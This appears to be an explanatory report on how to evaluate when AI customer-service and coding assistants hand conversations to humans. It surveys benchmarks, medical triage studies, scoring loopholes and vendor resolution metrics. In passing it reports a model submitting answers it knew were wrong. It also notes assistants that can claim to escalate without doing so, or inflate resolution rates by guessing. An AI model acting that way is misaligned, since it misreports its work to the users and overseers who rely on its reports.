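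With the hotel's threshold of 0.90, an assistant that is right 91.7% of the time should answer, and one that is right 55.4% of the time should hand over. These tasks aren't hotel chats, so the hotel can't simply adopt either number. But a router tuned on complete, clear questions could let the assistant continue far too often.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a breakdown between the user and the model, not a lack of ability. The results of *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) support this explanation, because training brought small open models to 92–100% of their single-turn performance when the information arrived gradually. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that the decline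 persists when models can search documents, as many support assistants can, but that at least one model keeps nearly all its single-turn performance.

A decline in performance over several turns isn't inevitable, but a company can't tell from a single-turn score whether its model will have one. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) got worse over several turns, and a higher single-turn score did not necessarily mean a smaller decline.

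If the assistant misreads a request early on, its replies can also mislead whoever reviews the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests a second model that works out what the user wants and then checks the assistant's work. When this model could see the assistant's earlier replies while working out the request, results were sometimes worse than with no checking. Telling it to ignore those replies didn't fix this, so the researchers removed them from that step.

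Removing all the assistant's messages doesn't work in every case. In a test with software tools, it reduced success to zero because the results of earlier actions appeared only in those messages. A supervisory agent or AI grader may therefore do best to work out the request from the user's messages first, then read the assistant's.

### What people do with a good answer

The studies of declining accuracy use simulated users, who always supply the facts eventually, but real people may not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o,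 Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

Given the full scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, most of whom used a search engine or a trusted website, chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and named relevant conditions more often.

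In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 95% when tested alone. Participants often left out important symptoms, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations opened with only part of the information. Participants also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. A score for the model alone doesn't measure either of these losses, or the effect of small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

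The models' scores on exam questions didn't predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people.

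The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. But even a better model can't guarantee that users will follow its advice, and advice to see a doctor is only a referral, which the user still has to act on.

### The dispute over emergency triage

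A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, shows how much one-turn results depend on the answer format. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions and tested each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately.

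ChatGPT Health chose an option that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%). Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses recommended too little urgency.

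*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency descriptions, in their basic version. With the original format, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, then fell to 21% when they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single-letter answer.

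All the free-text answers scored as errors told the patient to get medical care the same day. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders had to turn this into one letter and often chose C, which means care within 24–48 hours and is one level below an emergency. Across all 60 descriptions, about 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, but a single-turn test ends before the patient can reply.

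This weakens the 51.6% figure as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health. They acknowledge that each format produced new responses, so the models may have given different advice as well as received different grades. Free text also didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy. Patient-style messages with free answers raised it by 6.4 points in an earlier set of 17 scenarios, which language models generated under a physician's direction, but lowered it by 3.1 points on the original 60 descriptions.

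The two teams also disagree about what a real conversation would change. Ramaswamy and colleagues think their test overstates the product's performance, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients can answer questions, which could improve performance. Both effects are plausible, so the single-turn figure could be too high or too low, and only a test that continues past the first reply can show which.

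Even a correct triage decision may not lead to care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study by Judson and colleagues in which an AI tool classed some patients as emergencies, and 53% of them had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or not needed it. A test that scored only the tool's replies would still have counted every correctly identified emergency as a success.

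### When one turn is enough

Ramaswamy and colleagues' single-turn test was well suited to finding their most useful result for developers. They described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line for all 16 versions of the message, but for none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

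A single turn is enough to show this fault, because the danger is clear from the message, the laboratory results don't reduce it, and a tester can see whether the banner appears. Single-turn tests are enough when the message alone determines what the system should do and the developer wants to know whether the system does it. Other examples are a refund above the assistant's limit and a customer's plain request for a person, especially where the law requires the company to honour that request however well the assistant might have answered.

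Such tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can change one sentence in the assistant's instructions, run the same 300 messages again within minutes and see which results changed. If the assistant recognises all 300 requests for a person, the true miss rate for similar requests is probably below 1%. The Oxford researchers needed almost eight weeks to collect their data, and repeating that after every small change would be impractical. The saving over simulated conversations is smaller. Laban and Hayashi estimate that they spent about $5,000 on around 200,000 simulated conversations, or about 2.5 cents each.

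The test should include messages that shouldn't trigger a handoff, such as a question about a travel agent. It should also check that the assistant called the handoff tool and didn't just claim to be connecting the guest.

Failing such a test is good evidence of a fault, but passing it is much weaker evidence that escalation works. If the hotel's assistant ignores "I want to talk to a person", the developer can fix that without studying the queue. But even if the assistant calls the tool every time, the developer still has to find out whether anyone answers.

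## Tests that include the handoff

A test must continue after the assistant asks for help to measure whether asking does any good. A second language model usually plays the user, with instructions that the assistant can't see about what the user wants. The assistant gets working tools and a problem it can't solve alone, and is scored on whether it asked for help and whether it finished the job.

For the hotel, a test designer could write a scenario in which a receptionist promised the guest a refund but the booking record doesn't mention it, and let the assistant message a simulated front desk. The assistant would pass if the guest got the right refund, and would lose points for asking the front desk about things it could have looked up.

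### Hiding what only a person knows

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) applies this idea to agents that write software or query databases. Experts took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half software and half database, and planted three to five "blockers" in each. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but neither the database nor its documentation defines "quick".

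The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the agent receives the exact answer, and otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". When the researchers compared the model's judgments with human labels, they found that it wrongly rejected 9% of the valid questions. The agent keeps the task throughout, so the test covers asking a question but not transferring a conversation.

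Two checks ensure that the blockers matter. Reference models could pass a task no more than 5% of the time without the tool, and at least one model had to pass nearly 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

Most blockers become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. A router that judges a guest's first message probably has the same difficulty, because the assistant may not discover that it needs help until it looks up the booking.

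### Scoring the questions

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines the precision of the agent's questions with its recall of the blockers:

precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

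The same formula can score escalations. Precision is then the share of escalations that were needed, and recall is the share of needed escalations that the assistant made. But the formula weights the two equally, whatever the mistakes cost. Suppose 100 of the hotel's chats need a person. A cautious assistant has a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%, while a reluctant one has a recall of 50% and a precision of 90%. Both have an F1 of 64%. The cautious one escalates 180 chats at $6 each and misses ten at $60 each, for a total of $1,680. The reluctant one escalates about 56 and misses 50, for a total of about $3,330. A company that knows its costs should compare assistants by total cost and use F1 only as a rough guide.

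### A large gap that has narrowed

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with all the information supplied, and again with the blockers in place and the tool available. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts, which is generous compared with customer service, where the assistant usually gets only one attempt.

| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
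|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
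| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Part of the collapse comes from the benchmark's design. An agent must resolve every blocker to pass, so it can notice most of what it doesn't know and still fail most tasks. If Claude finds each of four database blockers 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. The same calculation gives far too low a pass rate for GPT-5.4, so independence is a rough assumption.

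The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, while Gemini asked between six and seven, many of them irrelevant. Claude sometimes realised that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Among one class of its failures, this happened 40% of the time (eight cases out of 20) when Claude had the tool for asking questions. The 45% rate highlighted in the paper comes from runs in which it had nobody to ask. A better estimate of confidence wouldn't have been enough in those cases, because Claude already had evidence that it was failing and didn't act on it.

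Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0, with margins of error of four or five points. GPT-5.3-Codex was last with 4.3. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks passed, but some differ from those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper, so it is fairer to compare Fable's 77.3 with the leaderboard's 38.3.

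The four original models passed between 77% and 87% of all tasks when they had full information, and the best current models do about as well when they have to ask for what is missing. The current models might do better with full information, in which case some of the gap between having information and having to ask for it would remain. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many irrelevant questions a model asked.

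### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned up to one more point in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and pass rates rose too.

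A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. That may be right, but the same judge answered the questions in both kinds of task, so the model may partly have learned how to phrase questions the judge would accept. Each test also used only 30 tasks, so one task moves the pass rate by more than three points.

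The rewards also implicitly set a value on a person's time. In a task with the average of 3.8 blockers, finding a new one earns about 0.56 points, while a wasted question loses 0.1, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a blocker is above about 15%. By the break-even rule, that threshold suits a company for which a mistake is six or seven times as bad as a question. A company with scarcer staff would need to raise the penalty for wasted questions before training, or the model would learn to interrupt them too often.

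### When a transfer and silence get the same score

A family of customer service tests began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays shoppers and airline passengers, each with private instructions. The assistant being tested has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It can also call transfer_to_human_agents, which the policy allows "if and only if" the request is beyond what the assistant can do.

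An assistant passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the assistant's messages contain any required facts, such as a refund amount. This makes scoring fast and objective, and lets the conversation take any course. But a transfer doesn't change the database, so the score often doesn't show whether the assistant was right to make one.

Two rules from the airline policy show the problem. If a passenger wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it, the assistant should transfer them. If a passenger wants to change the number of people on a booking, the assistant should refuse, because even a human agent can't do that. Neither request should change the database, so unless the task also requires particular text, the assistant passes whether it transfers the passenger, refuses or says nothing.

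Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, and an agent that printed all the data passed 40% and 9.6%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test an agent that always transfers. Since a transfer doesn't change the database, such an agent should pass at least the tasks that the silent agent passes. The scoring can also penalize transfers too heavily. If the assistant could have issued a refund itself but transfers the customer to a person, it fails the task, even if the person would have issued the refund a minute later.

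τ-bench introduced a useful measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight of eight. For a company, this is closer to what matters than the best of three, because guests with the same problem should get the same decision. It also flatters an agent that does nothing, whose score stays the same however many times it repeats the task.

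A developer can avoid most of these problems by recording whether each task requires, allows or forbids a transfer, and checking the assistant's tool calls against that record. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of trivial agents next to those of real ones. The hotel could, for example, run one agent that always transfers and another that never does. If its assistant can't clearly beat both, the test or the assistant needs more work.

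By May 2026, some models had nearly reached the maximum score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method for generating harder tasks automatically, and those models scored lower on them.

In the newest version, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI systems build the customer-service agent from a company's records. In some tasks they can also talk to a simulated client who knows requirements that the records leave out. Simulated customers then test the agent. In September 2026 the best AI-built agents passed 23.9% of the tests, compared with 82.2% for agents that experts wrote. The AI developers rarely questioned the client, so they missed requirements that a single question would have revealed. This is much the same failure as in HiL-Bench, but it happens while the agent is being built, before it serves any customers.

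The scoring now includes AI judges that grade messages against a rubric, which should make it harder for a silent agent to pass. It still doesn't cover what happens after the agent transfers a customer to a person.

### One simulated customer isn't enough

How often an assistant hands over can depend heavily on the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated users, each with a private description of their needs and habits. In most subject areas, including customer service, every conversation about a task began with the same question and first reply, so later differences came mainly from the user's behaviour and from chance.

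With one persona, 31.2% of conversations ended in a handoff, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of that persona's 179 handoffs (85%) as wrong. A developer who tested only with the neutral customer would have missed nearly all of these mistakes. A company that planned its staffing from the neutral result would also expect only about an eighth of the handoffs this type of customer produces.

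The simulated users can be unrealistic too. Yao and colleagues note that theirs could reason badly or miss details. One, for example, accepted a lamp the assistant had recommended but didn't check its features. They argue that real customers also vary, and that assistants should cope with all of them. That justifies including careless users in a test, but it doesn't show that simulated users are careless about the same things as real customers, or as often. In the Oxford medical study, the simulated patients did well in different scenarios from the real people, so a company can't assume that its simulated guests will have trouble in the same situations as its real ones.

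### What 90% precision and recall mean

Basing simulated customers on real ones can make them more realistic. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built at the British bank NatWest. It questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends them to the right team. The bank had no labelled chats to test it on, so the researchers created "digital twins", language models that imitate customers from past phone calls. They gave each twin a call transcript and details of the customer and the transactions.

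Across about 3,000 such cases, the assistant classified the problem up to 30.6% more accurately than the old phone menu. The paper gives only relative gains, so 30.6% could mean a rise from 50% to 65% or from 70% to 91%. These would leave very different numbers of customers with the wrong team.

A separate agent watches for customers who should leave the chat, such as those who want to stop or show signs of vulnerability. In tests with a set of trigger phrases, it had precision and recall above 90% in every main handoff scenario. This is a strong result, but it covers only those phrases, and a frightened customer may use different ones.

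As with the detector for planned violence, precision also depends on how common real cases are, and the paper doesn't report what share of the test messages called for a handoff. If half did, an agent with 90% precision and 90% recall in the test would have only 32% precision on real traffic where one message in twenty calls for a handoff. A company should estimate precision on a sample with the same mix as its real traffic.

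The agent may also refer a customer to a phone line rather than transfer them. The bank's figures measure how well the agent recognises that a customer needs help through another channel, so a referral could count as a successful handoff even if the customer never calls.

Specialists at the bank also answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with GPT-4.1's. The answers matched 79% to 92% of the time on factual matters such as compliance and accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. That may be no better than chance, since two raters who each said yes at random to three-quarters of the conversations would agree 62.5% of the time. Frustration is one of the most common reasons to escalate, so a company that lets a language model judge it should first compare the model's judgments with those of its own staff.

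### Too late or too early

A test can also use recorded chats instead of simulated ones. Qiscus, which sells customer-service software, had three members of its support team label every message in 100 real conversations. According to Qiscus' *5 Best LLMs for Customer Support, Based on Our Own Research*, they decided that 3,612 of the 4,265 messages should go to a person and labeled the rest as normal.

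The company then compared two designs. In one, a single agent answers questions and decides when to hand over. In the other, several specialised agents share the work, including one that routes messages. Qiscus' *AI Escalation Management* reports that the single agent tended to hand over too late and the group too early. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent flagged only 29% of the messages that should have gone to a person. The group sent on 54% of the normal messages. The choice of model mattered too, since a single agent using GPT-4.1 flagged 64%.

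The low figure counts messages, and a conversation needs only one handoff, so it doesn't directly support Qiscus's claim that customers stay stuck with the bot too long. If the agent flags each message that calls for a handoff 29% of the time, independently, it has an 82% chance of flagging at least one of the first five. Real misses probably cluster, so the true chance may be lower, but the agent could still be handing over most conversations fairly promptly. The measure Liu and colleagues devised for Taobao would describe its timing better, because it gives partial credit for a handoff a message or two early or late.

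The labels are also a problem because following them would send 85% of messages to people, which few companies could afford. A bot that flagged everything would score about 0.46 on the measure Qiscus uses to rank the designs, an average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of message. The single Gemini agent scored 0.33, and the best design scored 0.63. The group of agents seems better than flagging everything, but the results cover only two models and 100 conversations from one company, so they don't establish that dividing the work causes early handoffs in general.

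### After the simulated handoff

In all of these tests, the help is either perfect or missing. In τ-bench, nobody receives the transfer. The simulated person in HiL-Bench answers immediately, knows every answer and never gets tired of questions. The answer is as useful after 50 questions as after one, whereas *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* suggested that real help can come too late.

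Customers who give up are harder to simulate. Deng and colleagues let their simulated users choose when to end a conversation. They check whether these users stay in character and keep to the facts, but not whether they lose patience when real customers would.

A developer could add all of this to a test. Suppose two versions of the hotel's assistant correctly hand over the same 100 conversations, one after two failed attempts and the other after five. A test that stops at the tool call would give both a perfect score. If 5% of the remaining guests leave after each failed attempt, about 90 are still there when the first version hands over and 77 when the second does. If a fifth of those then leave the queue, operators speak to 72 guests with the first version and 62 with the second. If operators solve 85% of those guests' problems, they solve 61 with the first version and 53 with the second.

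The earlier handoff would then score better, but only because of the numbers the developer had put in. With a longer queue, or guests who are happy to keep trying, the difference could shrink or reverse. The hotel can find the right numbers only by tracking what real guests do.

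## Metrics and experiments that follow the user to the outcome

Tracking real guests helps a company only if it counts the right things. Suppose the hotel belongs to a chain whose assistant has 10,000 conversations a month, each about a different problem. The assistant solves 6,000 itself. It escalates another 3,000, all of which reach an operator, and the operators solve 2,700 of them. In the remaining 1,000 conversations, the guest gives up.

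The chain then moves the button for reaching a person behind two menus.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the assistant | 6,000 | 6,200 |
| Escalated to an operator | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Solved by an operator | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Abandoned by the guest | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Downstream task success | 87% | 80% |

Containment rises because it counts every conversation that doesn't reach a person, including the ones guests abandon. The assistant escalates 1,000 fewer cases but solves only 200 more, and 800 more guests give up. Operators solve 90% of the cases they receive, so they would have solved about 900 of those 1,000. The chain therefore solves about 700 fewer problems a month.

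At $6 per escalation, hiding the button saves the chain $6,000 but leaves 700 more problems unsolved. That is worthwhile only if each unsolved problem costs the chain less than about $8.57. At $60 each, the 700 problems cost $42,000.

### Formulas and denominators

All of the usual metrics can mislead when a company reads them alone.

| Metric | Formula | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Conversations passed to a person or supervisory agent / all conversations | It falls when answers improve, but also when the button is hard to find |
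| Containment rate | Conversations that end without reaching a person / all conversations | It includes people who gave up |
| Confirmed resolution rate | Conversations in which the customer says the answer helped / conversations the assistant answered | It misses satisfied customers who leave silently, and includes people who believe a wrong answer |
| Assumed resolution rate | Conversations in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help / conversations the assistant answered | It treats silence as success |
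| Escalation precision | Needed escalations / all escalations | An assistant that escalates one obvious case scores 100% |
| Escalation recall | Needed escalations made / all needed escalations | An assistant that escalates everything scores 100% |
| Time to a person | Total wait from request to an operator's first reply / customers who got a reply | It omits people who stopped waiting |
| Abandonment rate | Conversations the customer leaves unsolved / all conversations | It combines people who never asked anything with people who left a queue |
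| Repeated explanation rate | Handoffs after which the customer has to repeat information / handoffs that reach an operator | An operator's identity check can look like repetition |
| Retrial rate | Users who return about the same problem within, say, seven days / all users | It falls when people give up on the company |
| Satisfaction | Sum of ratings / number of ratings | Most customers don't leave a rating |
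| Serious harm rate | Cases of serious harm / all conversations | Such cases are too rare for a small sample to catch |
| Downstream task success | Problems solved by anyone within a set period / all problems | It ignores how long the solution took and what it cost |

Some of these rates overlap. A guest who leaves the queue counts as both escalated, because the assistant passed the case on, and contained, because no operator spoke to them. If 300 of the chain's 3,000 escalated guests left the queue, its escalation rate would still be 30%, but its containment rate would be 73%.

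In *Optimizing Fin AI Agent for customer escalation and interaction*, Dawn advises businesses to reduce unnecessary escalations and to monitor the share of conversations Fin sends to staff. That share doesn't distinguish necessary escalations from unnecessary ones, so people have to read a sample of conversations, including some that the assistant didn't escalate.

Suppose the chain's reviewers read 200 of the 3,000 escalated conversations and decide that 150 needed a person. Precision is 75%, so about 2,250 of the 3,000 escalations were needed. They also read 200 of the other 7,000 conversations and find ten that should have gone to a person, which suggests about 350 missed escalations in total. Recall is then 2,250 / (2,250 + 350), or 87%. Because the estimate of missed escalations rests on only ten cases, the true number could plausibly be between 190 and 630, which puts recall between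 78% and 92%. The reviewers could narrow this range by reading more of the conversations that ended in silence, where missed escalations are probably most common.

The most important choice in reporting waiting times is which guests to count. If 100 guests ask for a person, 60 reach one in two minutes and 40 leave after ten minutes, the average completed wait is two minutes, which excludes the 40 who left. Reporting that 60% of those who asked reached a person within five minutes is more informative. Waits should be measured from the guest's first request, even if the router didn't recognise it.

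A company should also split abandonment by stage, because people who hang up at the greeting need a different remedy from people who leave after three bad answers. *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026) describes an analysis by the AI company Upfirst of more than 450,000 phone calls to 503 AI receptionists. In that analysis, most hang-ups came in the first few seconds, before callers had interacted with the AI, and the AI's settings explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-up rates.

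Reviewers need to search for serious harm separately, because a random sample can miss it. If they find none in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 cases a month for the chain. They are more likely to find it in complaints, disputed card payments and reports from staff.

Measuring downstream task success requires defining "solved" for each kind of problem. For a double charge, the payment system can confirm the refund. If the guest wasn't entitled to one, a correct and clear refusal should count as success, because otherwise the assistant could improve its score by giving money away.

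### What platforms call "resolved" and "escalated"

Vendors define the terms differently. The definitions below come from Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, HubSpot's *Analyze customer agent's performance* and Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*.

| Platform | Resolved | Escalated |
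|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for a person or saying it failed | Fin passes the conversation to staff because the customer asked or the business's settings required it |
| Zendesk | "Contained": the AI handles the request without human involvement or follow-up. "Verified": further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome | "Assisted escalation": the AI contributes before a human agent completes the resolution |
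| Microsoft | The customer confirms success, or the session ends without confirmation and the software's logic implies success | The "Escalate" topic or the transfer step runs, whether or not a person receives the conversation |
| HubSpot | The AI shares a source or performs an action, and the customer triggers no handoff within 72 hours | Any transfer to a human agent, including one that staff make manually |
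| Salesforce | An automated detector judges that the session fully resolved the task | The session moves to a support representative or another AI agent |

Suppose the assistant tells the guest that the hotel returns duplicate payments within five working days. The guest doesn't believe it and closes the window. After 24 hours of silence, Fin records an assumed resolution. According to Fin's pricing page, the business then pays $0.99 even if the customer left frustrated, but nothing if Fin detects the frustration and escalates. Microsoft would probably record an implied resolution when the session times out. HubSpot would count the case as resolved after 72 hours if the assistant had shared a help article.

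Zendesk adds a check by a language model. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the check runs after 72 hours of inactivity in the standard messaging product and, by default, two hours after the first message in the advanced version. This should catch some conversations in which the customer was plainly unhappy. But the model has only the conversation to go on, and in this example all four systems would classify the conversation before the refund was due.

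A user's silence counts differently if the assistant's last message was a question. In that case, Fin doesn't record a resolution, and Microsoft records an abandoned session. An assistant can therefore raise its resolution rate by guessing instead of asking. Language models already tend to answer too early in long conversations.

Vendors also differ in how they count resolutions when staff are involved. If a staff member approves Fin's draft or supplies the answer, and Fin sends it, Intercom still counts a Fin resolution. In HubSpot, a manual transfer to staff doesn't by itself stop a conversation from counting as resolved by the AI. Once HubSpot has set that status, a later transfer request or complaint doesn't change it. Intercom, by contrast, withdraws the charge for a Fin resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

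A planned transfer can count as a success or an escalation, depending on where the business wrote the instruction. Since March 2026, Intercom has charged for a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin follows a set procedure that ends with a transfer to staff. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains that the same transfer is a free escalation if a workspace-wide rule triggers it. Charging for planned handoffs is reasonable, because collecting the facts for an operator is useful work, and the charge gives Intercom less reason to discourage them. The charge for assumed resolutions gives Intercom more reason to discourage handoffs. If the chain's 1,000 extra contained conversations all met Fin's definition of a resolution, the chain would pay Intercom $990 more a month while 700 fewer guests had their problems solved.

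Microsoft usefully separates escalations planned under a business rule, such as for a bank transfer above $25,000, from those that follow repeated failure and those the user requested. But a failed handover counts the same as a successful one. Time limits also vary, even within a company. According to Microsoft's current analytics page, a session counts as abandoned after 30 minutes, but another Microsoft page gives the limit as one hour.

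"Deflection" is defined even more loosely. Fin includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting negatively. Zendesk counts any conversation that doesn't end in escalation, even if the assistant's last message was the default reply it gives when it hasn't understood. Salesforce's training page defines a deflected session in one place as any that ended without escalation, and in another as one that the user chose to end. In the page's worked example, 42% of sessions escalate and 38% are deflected, but under the broader definition the deflection rate should be 58%.

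### When the denominator changes

A resolution rate can rise without the assistant solving any more problems. *Update to Fin performance metrics*, by Sher, describes a business with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin is active in 750 and resolves 250. In another 250, Fin was active but had no chance to answer, for instance because a rule sent the topic straight to staff. Until the summer of 2026, Fin's resolution rate counted those conversations in the denominator, giving 250/750, or 33%. It now excludes them, giving 250/500, or 50%. The change makes sense if the aim is to judge Fin's answers, and Sher points out that the share of all conversations Fin resolves stays at 25%. But a manager who compares June with August would see a large increase even though Fin's performance hadn't changed.

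In May 2026, Zendesk began counting contained resolutions as well as verified ones in its automated resolution rate, though it still charges only for verified ones. The change would raise the rate from 40% to 60% for a business with 4,000 verified and 2,000 contained resolutions in 10,000 conversations.

Salesforce's figures for its own help site are harder to interpret. In April 2025 the company reported that its Agentforce assistant was resolving more than 84% of customer questions. A more recent Salesforce page gives a figure of more than 63%, across over five million conversations. The assistant may have become worse, but the lower figure could also reflect a change in how Salesforce counts, or the fact that the assistant now also answers phone calls and works in seven languages.

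VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* reports both the 84% figure and a 5% fall in support cases, and both can be true. At 45,000 conversations a week and an 84% resolution rate, the assistant would resolve about two million conversations a year. Salesforce's support team also receives around two million requests a year, so a 5% fall is about 100,000. This suggests that roughly one resolved conversation in twenty replaced a support case. Many of the other customers might have found an article themselves or never contacted anyone. The calculation could understate the benefit if the number of cases would otherwise have grown.

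Checking a sample of tickets by hand is a simple safeguard against overcounting automated resolutions. In a comment below Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one business reports that about 30% of roughly 100 tickets in its first test hadn't been resolved automatically. In its example, a customer viewed some suggested articles, and a member of staff replied more than 72 hours later, on Monday morning. By then the software had already counted the ticket as resolved by the articles. Any business could repeat this test in an afternoon, though the 30% figure comes from a single Zendesk customer under an older rule.

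### One record for one problem

Most of these metrics depend on a log that continues after the handoff. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), part of a guide to testing AI systems, recommends a single record that runs until the user's need is met or the session ends. The record should include the decision to hand over and the reason, the context passed on, the waiting time, the operator's actions, the final resolution and whether the operator had enough context.

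For the double charge, the record would start with the guest's message and the assistant's lookup of two €180 payments, followed by the router's estimate of 0.85, its threshold of 0.90, the note, and the time the operator replied. The operator could tick a box if the guest had to repeat something. The record should also confirm that the transfer reached the other system, since an assistant can say it has escalated a case when it hasn't.

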